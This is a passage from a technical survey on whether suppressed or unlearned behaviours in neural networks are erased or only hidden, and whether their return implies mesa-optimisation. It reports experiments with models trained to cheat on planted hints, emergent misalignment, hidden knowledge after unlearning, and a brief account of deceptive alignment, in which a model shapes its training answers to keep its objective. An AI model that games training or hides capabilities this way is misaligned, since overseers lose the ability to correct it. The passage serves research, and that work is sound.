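GRPO makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the mean for its group. If all eight answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no gradient. Researchers met this problem in 2026 experiments on models they had trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following an answer planted in the prompt. They tried to remove the cheating by rewarding honest answers. One model with 4 billion weights cheated in all eight answers to each of thirty prompts, even when the researchers made its sampling far more random than usual, and GRPO left its cheating at 100%. The model produced no honest answers for GRPO to reward, and GRPO cannot recover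 a thoroughly suppressed behaviour for the same reason.

### A unit that passes no gradient

Even training directly on the behaviour can fail if a unit on the path to the output is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input no longer change its output. A clipped ReLU, which cuts its sum *s* off at both ends, shows how:

*s* = *wx* + *b*, *y* = min(1, max(0, *s*))

Here *x* is the strength of a feature, between 0 and 1. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.1, a feature at full strength gives an output of 0.9. If suppression lowers *b* to −1.5, *wx* + *b* is −0.5 at full strength and lower at any weaker strength, so the output is always zero.

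The researcher then trains on the feature at full strength with a target output of 0.9 and a loss of ½(*y* − 0.9)². The gradient on the bias is the error times the slope of the curve, which is −0.9 × 0 = 0. The gradient on *w* and the gradient that the unit passes back to earlier layers are zero for the same reason, so training changes nothing, however long it runs. Setting *b* back to −0.1 by hand restores the output at once. A unit can also get stuck at the upper cut-off. If *b* rises to 1.5, the unit outputs 1 whether or not the feature is present, and its gradients are again zero.

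If the curve has a slope of 0.01 below zero, training can still restore the behaviour, but slowly. When only the bias trains, at a learning rate of 0.1, the sum takes about 550 steps to rise to zero, so a researcher who stopped at step 500 would have reported that the behaviour had been deleted. Once the sum reaches zero, the output regains half its old strength within seven steps.

The suppressed ReLU networks of Samanta and colleagues were nearly in this position, because B's output was exactly zero on almost every input. Training on B's loss would have produced almost no gradient, but restoring one number brought back most of the detection.

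Scores based on slow relearning would count the stuck unit as a perfect deletion. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures the delay by adding up the excess loss over the whole of relearning:

delay = sum over steps *t* of (loss after *t* steps − lowest possible loss)

A network whose excess loss starts at 8 and halves at each step has a delay of 8 + 4 + 2 + …, or 16. One whose excess loss starts at 2 and falls by a tenth at each step has a delay of 20, although it had much less to recover. The stuck unit's excess loss stays at 0.405 for ever, so its delay is infinite. The paper's theory excludes this case by assuming that training always reaches the best weights. Its unlearning method is designed to lengthen the delay, and the measure gives no more credit for deletion than for obstruction.

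### Same outputs, different weights

The best evidence that a network can really lose a capability comes from comparing networks that behave alike. For *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, researchers pretrained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They pretrained a second network of the same design on the English alone and called it the oracle. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two nearly matched. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.

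Finally, the researchers fine-tuned all three networks on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and compared each network's best result at each step. The network that had once known Korean regained it quickly. The copy that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The networks ranked in the same order at every learning rate. A version of the experiment with 300 million weights, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

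The two copies had the same design, teacher and relearning data, and nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something those weights carried over, which no test of the outputs had shown. The oracle, which had not copied anything, learned at the same speed as the slow copy, so copying does not make a network slow to learn. The experiment has two weaknesses. The copies' outputs matched only on the kind of text used for copying, and the once-bilingual copy had received more training in total than the others, which may explain a little of its lead.

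Researchers only have an oracle if they build one, so the team repeated the copying with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. One method trained the arithmetic network to spread its probability evenly on multiplication and division questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The fresh copy again relearned much more slowly than the network it was copied from.

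A fresh start costs about as much as pretraining. The researchers therefore tried damaging the unlearned network part of the way and repairing it against its own earlier outputs:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly released model, where the researchers could use only a tiny fraction of the original training data for the repair. At α = 0.6 the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 25%, no better than guessing. At α = 0.25 it scored 49%, but the method was then no better than others at combining resistance to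 relearning with general ability.

Bruce Lee, who led the work, argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal. He thinks a capability has no separate place in the network, because the same weights support many behaviours, and he suspects that no low-compute method applied after training will withstand a determined attempt at relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues offer some support for the role of weight damage, having found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how well their classifiers resisted relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that which weights change also matters.

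### Suppression during pretraining

If a capability is hard to remove once it has formed, a developer can try to stop it forming, for example by filtering the unwanted subject out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether active suppression adds anything to filtering. They pretrained models with up to about a billion weights on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the top 20% by volume. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent to raise the loss on the most medical of the removed pages.

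They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles and counted the tokens it needed before it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained without filtering did. The table gives the counts in millions.

| Weights (millions) | Page filtering | Filtering single tokens | Page filtering, then RMU | Page filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
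| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as the filtered one. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Every model eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Each result comes from a single pretraining run.

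The filtered model is close to a control that was never trained on medicine, so a model that had merely lost its medical knowledge should relearn at about the same speed. The suppressed model was 20 times slower than the filtered one. This may be partly because filtering let some medical text through, while suppression removed what the model had learned from it. Suppression may also have left an obstacle that fine-tuning had to clear first, as in the grammar network that took longer to relearn its lowest-level rules than a new network took to learn them. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' internals, so their counts measure how much fine-tuning the capability required, but not why it required so much.

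Another of their experiments shows that deeper suppression can be less durable. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. When pretraining and suppression shared these averages, a model with 224 million weights finished with a medical loss 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 when each kept its own. But the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model to catch up, while the one with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within a few steps.

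### Comparing methods by how long they last

Most developers have to suppress behaviour in a model that already exists. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of suppressing a behaviour in models they had trained to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a hint changed a right answer to the hinted wrong one. In a model with 20 billion weights, the rate was 26% before this training and 70% after it. Fine-tuning on honest answers cut it to 6.0%, GRPO to 6.3%, and PEARL, a variant of GRPO, to 1.7%.

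After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates rose to 11.5%, 12.7% and 3.8%. All three are well below 26%, the rate before the model learned to cheat. The rises may therefore be a drift back towards ordinary suggestibility, which would happen even if none of the trained cheating had survived.

Gradient ascent gave the most misleading result. It reduced hint-following in a model with 4 billion weights to 0.3%, the lowest rate in the comparison, but the model had stopped producing coherent answers and got only 0.3% of the hinted questions right. Further training restored its general ability, and with enough examples of cheating, hint-following increased too.

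PEARL takes the opening of a cheating answer, has the model continue from there and rewards it for reaching the right answer anyway. This trains the model on situations that an already well-behaved model would never produce by itself. He and colleagues also tested PEARL on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They suppressed the misalignment, then resumed training on the same kind of code. When they had used ordinary fine-tuning to suppress it, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 3.6% to 17.4% after 6,000 examples. With GRPO, the rate stayed below 1% at that point and reached 3.2% after 18,000 examples. With PEARL, it stayed close to zero throughout. This suppression is unusually durable, but because PEARL is designed to teach recovery from a bad start, its models may resist the further training by using a new skill while still having the old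 tendency. On the smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL when the further training contained many examples of following hints.

The 2026 experiments in which GRPO had nothing to reward also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning could delete cheating. It removed 83% of the cheating on average. In one comparison, the cheating rate afterwards was between 26% and 34%, about the same as in models that had never learned to cheat, and later training on harmless questions did not bring the cheating back. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had erased it. Equal rates do not establish erasure, because in the oracle experiment the once-bilingual network also matched a network that had never learned Korean. The later training was not a fair test of recovery either, because it suppressed cheating itself, reducing the rate from 89% to 36% even in models where the first round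 had failed to remove it.

### Why preference training can leave a behaviour in place

In the same experiments, direct preference optimisation reduced cheating by about 1% on average in eight of nine conditions. The ninth was a success, with cheating down from 99% to 31%, until another round of preference training sent it back up to 90.5%. The method's loss explains how training can appear to finish without changing the behaviour. For each prompt it compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and Δ₀ the same difference in a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training. The loss is

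ln(1 + e^(−β(Δ − Δ₀)))

where β is a constant, and it pushes Δ upwards with strength β/(1 + e^(β(Δ − Δ₀))). The loss depends only on how much Δ has improved on the reference.

Suppose the reference strongly prefers the cheating answer, with Δ₀ = −20, and β = 1. When training has raised Δ to −10, the push has fallen to about 0.00005 and the loss is almost zero, but the cheating answer is still e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the honest one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this weakness premature satisfaction and proposes ignoring the reference on pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer. In the example, the push would then depend on Δ alone and stay close to 1.

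Saturation may not explain every failure. The researchers also tried β = 0.01, at which the loss would not flatten until Δ had moved by several hundred, and the cheating hardly changed either. The loss also depends only on the particular answers in the training pairs, so a model can reduce it by making one wording of a cheating answer less likely while other wordings become more likely.

### Neurons that mask knowledge

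Preference training left the cheating visible. Other methods hide what a model knows so well that only its internals reveal it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, proposed a way to tell hiding from erasing by measuring each neuron's influence on the answer that a model is supposed to forget:

influence = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influence of the neurons that support the answer. If unlearning instead leaves a supporting neuron with an influence of +3 and creates an opposing neuron with an influence of −3, the answer disappears from the output but its support remains. Yang, Kim and colleagues found that several common unlearning methods increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence.

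They also found a trace in the model's later layers. They converted the activity there directly into probabilities and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the model had lost the fact, this should happen half the time. After gradient difference, it happened only about a fifth of the time in some layers, so the model must still have been using information about the right answer to lower its probability.

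The researchers' own method, SSIUU, penalises changes to negative influences during unlearning, so that shrinking the positive ones is the easier way to lower the loss. They compared it with other methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 90. They retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten questions and scored it on the rest.

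| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 |

SSIUU recovered least. The forgotten set had only about 40 questions, so the retraining used about four, and some of the recovery may come from relearning the style of the answers. The researchers did not include a control model that had never been trained on the forgotten set, which would have shown how much.

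A second test used real facts about celebrities, in questions with three choices. After retraining on 1,000 everyday instructions, Llama models unlearned by the various methods answered between 13% and 33% of the forgotten questions correctly. Guessing among three choices gives 33%, so training that reshuffled the answers could produce scores like these. Yang and colleagues count them as recovery because the test included only questions that the unlearned models had got wrong, so every score started at zero. The gains after retraining on a tenth of the celebrity questions are better evidence, reaching 68% for gradient ascent and 15% for SSIUU.

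Because the influence measure multiplies by a gradient, it can miss a neuron that still supports the forgotten answer. If the neuron acts only through a saturated unit like the clipped ReLU, a small change in its activity does not alter the output, so its influence is exactly zero, as it would be if unlearning had erased that support. Changing the saturated unit's bias, or making a large change to the neuron's activity, could reveal the difference.

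## Whether recovery shows that the network is optimising

When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned models whose refusals they had suppressed, the refusals came back although the edit that suppressed them was still almost entirely in place. One could argue from this result that the network is optimising for the behaviour, since the behaviour returned by a new route after researchers had blocked the old one. The argument assumes that anything that reaches the same end by different means, depending on what is in its way, has that end as a goal.

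We often infer people's goals from how they respond to obstacles. Someone who takes the bus when the car won't start, and walks when the bus doesn't come, probably wants to get to work. Whether this reasoning applies to a neural network depends on what "optimising" means and on what process found the new route to the behaviour.

### What counts as an optimiser

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights for ones that lower the loss. The paper calls it the base optimiser, and calls the loss or reward it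 works on the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective.

The objective a network learns can differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might head for the door or for the furniture, because seeking doors and seeking red objects fit the training equally well.

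A mesa-objective also differs from a behavioural objective, which is whatever an observer would infer from the system's outputs. An observer could credit a bottle cap with the objective of keeping water in the bottle, but the cap runs no search, although its designer did. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that being an optimiser is a property of internal structure, not behaviour. On this definition, recovery alone cannot prove that a network is an optimiser, but it could still be evidence if no simpler structure would plausibly behave the same way.

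Other writers use "mesa-optimiser" more loosely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies it to any model that does its own optimisation, for instance by planning, which is close to the original definition. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimisers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goals, although under the original definition the two may agree. That definition requires search, but Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour that worries them, which is a system pushing towards a coherent but unsafe objective.

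### What finds the new route

In a recovery experiment, gradient descent changes the weights between the suppression of a behaviour and its return. If a projection blocks one direction, training lowers the loss through the others. The experiment therefore does involve optimisation towards one objective by varying means, but the base optimiser does this rather than the network.

In the worked example of the linear network that Fel and colleagues analysed, the right output was *y* = *c* + 2*s*, and after the projection had removed *s*, the weights on *s* started to change at a rate of (2, 0). If the researcher changes the target to *y* = *c* − 2*s*, the error on each example becomes 2*s* instead of −2*s*. The weights on *s* then start to change at a rate of (−2, 0), so the network builds the opposite dependence just as fast.

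In real networks, training is rarely equally easy in both directions, because the weights left by earlier training favour one of them. This would be savings, meaning faster relearning of something learned before, which Hinton and Plaut's network showed for strings of random digits.

Behaviours sometimes return during further training that does not reward them. This does not show that the network is optimising for them, because their return can be a side effect of training on something else.

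Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the model writes the answers it trains on. A network with its own objective and enough information about how training works could in principle produce answers that keep training from changing that objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls this deceptive alignment. If this happened, the network's answers would be part of the reason a suppressed behaviour returned. The recovery curve would look the same if the suppression were merely shallow, so evidence of deceptive alignment would have to come from elsewhere, such as a model with fixed weights that behaves differently when its prompt suggests that it is being trained.

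The usual vocabulary makes it seem easier than it is to infer optimisation from recovery. Ji and colleagues wrote that models "resist" alignment and "rebound" from it, but both words describe how losses and scores change. A rubber band also resists stretching and rebounds, so neither word implies that the network is optimising.

### Persistence with fixed weights

In self-repair, the network compensates within a single run, without gradient descent. A lookup table can do the same with no search and no objective. Suppose a program stores the answers to 1,000 questions in two identical copies and reads the second copy only when it finds a blank in the first. Erasing an answer from the first copy does not change the output, and the answer is lost only if it is erased from both. With ten copies, an answer would survive nine erasures. The number of blocked routes a behaviour survives is therefore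 better evidence of how many routes there are than of whether the network has aims.

It is reasonable to say that a thermostat has a goal, in a weak sense. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C on a day when it is 10°C outside. The room loses 2 degrees an hour and the heater can add 6, so the thermostat runs the heater for a third of the time. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles to 4 degrees an hour, the heater runs for two thirds of the time and the room stays at 20°C. The thermostat makes this adjustment without its designer stepping in, and it contains a target that anyone can read and change. But it follows only one rule, which turns the heater on below the target and off above it. If the loss reaches 7 degrees an hour, the room cools and the thermostat keeps following the same rule, without comparing running the heater with closing the window.

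Reaching the same result by varied means may imply a goal only in a sense too weak to show that the network is optimising. Evidence that it is optimising must rule out the possibility that the recovery comes from a lookup table, a simple feedback mechanism like a thermostat's, or the training algorithm. Four tests provide most of the evidence needed to exclude these alternatives.

| System | Reaches its end with nothing retrained | Copes with an obstacle nobody prepared for | Has an objective that can be edited | Does better with more computation |
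|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a backup copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only if more or less heat is enough | Yes, the set temperature | No |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes | Yes, within the rules | Yes, the scoring of positions | Yes |

Freezing the weights rules out gradient descent as the cause of recovery, and testing the network on obstacles unlike any in training rules out stored backups. If a researcher can find the objective, edit it and predict what the system will do next, the objective is more than an observer's summary. More computation on the same input helps a system that is still comparing options but not one that has already looked up its answer. These tests are best used together, because a network could pass some without being an optimiser, and an optimiser that searches badly could fail some.

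### Learning after training has stopped

A network with fixed weights can also improve by learning from its inputs. In 2018, DeepMind researchers described recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on a long series of related tasks. After the researchers froze the weights, the networks still improved within each new task because their activations carried information from one choice to the next. The researchers described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. A summary on an AI safety research forum drew a lot of attention, and some readers took the result as evidence that mesa-optimisers arise easily and are hard to avoid.

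A critic replied that this was basic theory. When an agent cannot see everything that matters, its best choice depends on what it has observed so far, including past rewards. Training that works at all should therefore produce a network whose choices depend on its history, and the term "learning algorithm" adds nothing to the prediction.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network doesn't know which is which. It could stay with a machine that has just paid and switch from one that hasn't, a rule that fits in a table with four entries. In the long run, this rule plays the better machine 90% of the time and wins on 82% of plays, against 50% for choosing at random. The best possible strategy is only slightly more complex. It adds 1 to a counter whenever the left machine pays or the right one doesn't, subtracts 1 in the other two cases, and plays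 left when the counter is positive. Its winning rate approaches 90%. This is learning in the ordinary sense, but it requires only a policy that depends on observations, with no search.

Defenders of the original reading had a better argument than the improvement itself, based on evidence about the network's internal structure. The DeepMind researchers had found units inside the network that seemed to track the value of the options. Others cited work arguing that such networks approximate Bayesian inference, as the counter does, rather than merely repeating whatever won last time. The critic accepted both descriptions as reasonable, but a running estimate of value is only one part of an optimiser.

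The dispute matters for any test with frozen weights, because the model may relearn a suppressed behaviour from examples in the prompt. If it does, its persistence is no more a sign of an aim than the slot-machine player's.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The most exact evidence of an optimisation algorithm inside a network also comes from in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent.

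Take a linear model that predicts *y* as *Wx*, and *N* examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). If *W* starts at zero and the loss is half the average squared error, one step at learning rate η changes the prediction for a new input *x* from zero to

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*)

An attention layer compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier positions, weighted by how well they match. If the matching score is *x*ᵢ·*x* and the information is *y*ᵢ, the layer computes the same sum as one step of gradient descent. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, one step moves *W* from 0 to 2, so the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6. The attention layer has matching scores of 3 and 6, and it reaches the same prediction, 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, without any change to the transformer's weights.

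The construction shows only that such a layer can exist. The researchers then trained a single layer on a stream of regression problems, each with a new random rule. Its weights matched the constructed ones, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the output. The trained layer also made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs of a different size from those it was trained on.

Language models train on next-token prediction, not regression problems, so a later paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), used that task. Each sequence came from a new random system, so a network could not succeed by memorising any one system. One-layer networks again learned a single step of gradient descent almost exactly. As sequences got longer, standard transformers with 3 and 7 layers improved in nearly the same way as 3 and 7 steps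 of a multi-layer algorithm that the researchers had derived. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more impressive. The same networks could then solve regression problems placed in the prompt, a task they had never trained on.

The evidence is less direct for the deeper networks, since matching error curves and successful probes do not identify an algorithm the way matching weights do. The researchers also limit their conclusion to controlled synthetic settings.

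How far the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent extends to real language models is disputed. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two in LLaMa-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but the order in the prompt changes a language model's answers. In-context learning and fine-tuning also changed the model's output probabilities differently. The original construction requires weight matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMa's are much denser. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi call the equivalence an open hypothesis. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still lists gradient descent alongside two rival accounts. In one, the model infers the task by approximate Bayesian reasoning, and in the other, particular attention heads find and copy matching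 patterns.

In a forum discussion, one critic argued that the small transformers do not meet Hubinger's definition because the objective does not appear anywhere in the network. The layer computes a formula that happens to be the gradient step for squared error. The researcher can change η by rescaling the weights, but there is no component to edit that would make the layer minimise absolute error instead. The critic said that if a fixed formula counts as optimising, then so does any program, since one can always invent a function that its output maximises.

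The reply was that gradient descent on a loss is a clear case of optimisation, and that requiring an adjustable objective sets no obvious cut-off, since it is unclear whether a circuit that could switch between three losses would qualify. Both sides have a point, but the editing test supports the critic. A transformer that takes gradient steps has a much more specific structure than a bottle cap, and the examples in the prompt determine what it fits, but the measure of a good fit is built into its arithmetic. That measure also concerns only prediction, so even if these networks count as optimisers, they are not choosing actions for their effects on the world.

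*MesaNet* (2025) builds an in-context optimiser into the architecture. The models scored best or second best on average in tests of recalling information from the prompt. This suggests that such an optimiser is useful, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary training produces one, because the designers built it in.

### Planning a rhyme

There would be more reason to think the invented rhyming model has an aim if it chose its rhyme word first and then wrote a line leading up to it. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of this in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model showed activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the next line. When the researchers injected activity for a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

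Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why injecting a representation gives better evidence of planning than observing a network's activity. A probe could predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though no planning is involved. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest of the five Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. On rhyming couplets, even large models seldom planned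 far ahead.

Two other papers found that the couplet result does not carry over easily to other models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families. Changing those activations changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept drawing on the rhyme word in the previous line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the injection on four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a rhyme word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin's method could have missed a plan stored in some other form, and the models were hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result limits the original finding but does not refute it.

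Even the positive result does not show that the network is optimising. The experiments found two candidate words at the line break but did not identify anything that scores them. A model could settle on "rabbit" because the word is strongly associated with carrots, and then write a line that ends with it. That would be planning, because the model represents the outcome in advance, but it would not be a search for the best outcome.

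### A network that plans its moves

The strongest case comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning procedure. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and smaller rewards for placing boxes, and lost 0.1 for every step.

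The researchers then fixed the weights and made the agent stand still at the start of each level while the network kept running. Six such steps let it solve an additional 4.7% of levels. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the network, unlike the slot-machine player, receives no new information, and the benefit must come from computation. The benefit was largest on levels with long solutions and on levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. By 16 steps, the gain had shrunk slightly.

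The network had apparently learned to give itself extra time. In some levels the agent walked in a circle before touching any box, although it lost points for each step. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Circling therefore seems to have the same effect on the network as standing still.

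Taufeeque and colleagues could read a plan from the activations and change the agent's moves by editing it. But they found no sign that the agent held several plans at once or compared plans. They wrote that their probes gave "very little evidence in favor of search" and could not rule out that the agent was using elaborate rules of thumb.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a network of the same design more strictly. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the network's activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and to set only the first direction of the long route. The network filled in the rest and took the long route. Edits in the last layer worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own route and 80.6% for the route of a box, compared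 with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. Edits in the first layer worked less well, succeeding in 56.2% of trials for boxes, compared with 31.5% for random edits. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the plan changes when walls appear or disappear during a level, which a stored backup would not cover.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing search by tracing how the weights build a plan. Certain groups of units, one for each direction, represent the moves that a box or the agent will make from each square. The network extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so that another can take its place. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger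 one suppresses the weaker. In one level, both paths were active until one suppressed the other, and cutting the connections between them left both active. Erasing the memory of the units that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the remaining units.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The evidence that their network searches is good, but the evidence that it has an explicit objective is weaker. Training penalised every step, so a network that scored plans as training did would score long paths lower. Their network's path activity does not represent length. The network usually takes the shorter path because the search connects that one to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. The strength of a path serves as both the plan and its score.

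Editing a route also tests something different from editing an objective. If a researcher changed the network's record of where a target is, and the network then computed a route to the new place, that would come closer to editing an objective, like turning the thermostat's dial. The network's design also suits planning, because it runs its layers three times for each move and its units form a grid like the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a more ordinary design, but they leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

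None of this evidence came from suppressing the behaviour and watching it return. Because the weights were fixed, the researchers could attribute every change of route to the network.

### Trying to isolate an objective by retraining

An experiment described on an AI safety forum tried to find an objective through further training. A researcher trained a small agent on one reward until it performed well, then trained it on a second reward in the same environment. The agent had already learned the environment, so the change in its weights should mostly reflect the change in its objective. To test this, the researcher subtracted that change from the agent's weights after the first stage of training, expecting the result to avoid the second reward. The researcher then briefly retrained this agent on the first reward to repair any general damage. It showed no visible tendency to avoid the second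 reward.

The method assumed that the agent computes each move from a stored objective and a model of its environment. If training instead stores the moves themselves in the weights, training on a new reward changes those moves, and there may be no objective to isolate. Further training may also refine the agent's knowledge of the environment, causing other changes.

The other assumption was that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect. This can fail with just two weights that multiply each other. Suppose the agent's tendency to seek the second reward is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and training raises each to 3, so the tendency rises from 1 to 9. Subtracting the change from the original weights gives −1 and −1, whose product is 1, so the agent seeks the second reward as much as it did at the start.

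The researcher suggested repeating the second stage with many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, so that effects specific to one reward cancel. But each reward would presumably push the objective in a different direction, so averaging could also cancel the changes that matter. Looking for weights that change in every run, regardless of direction, would avoid this problem, but it would also pick out any weights that training adjusts whenever the task changes, whether or not they hold an objective. Commenters raised the more basic doubt that an agent this small may have no single objective and may instead follow many rules that apply in different situations.
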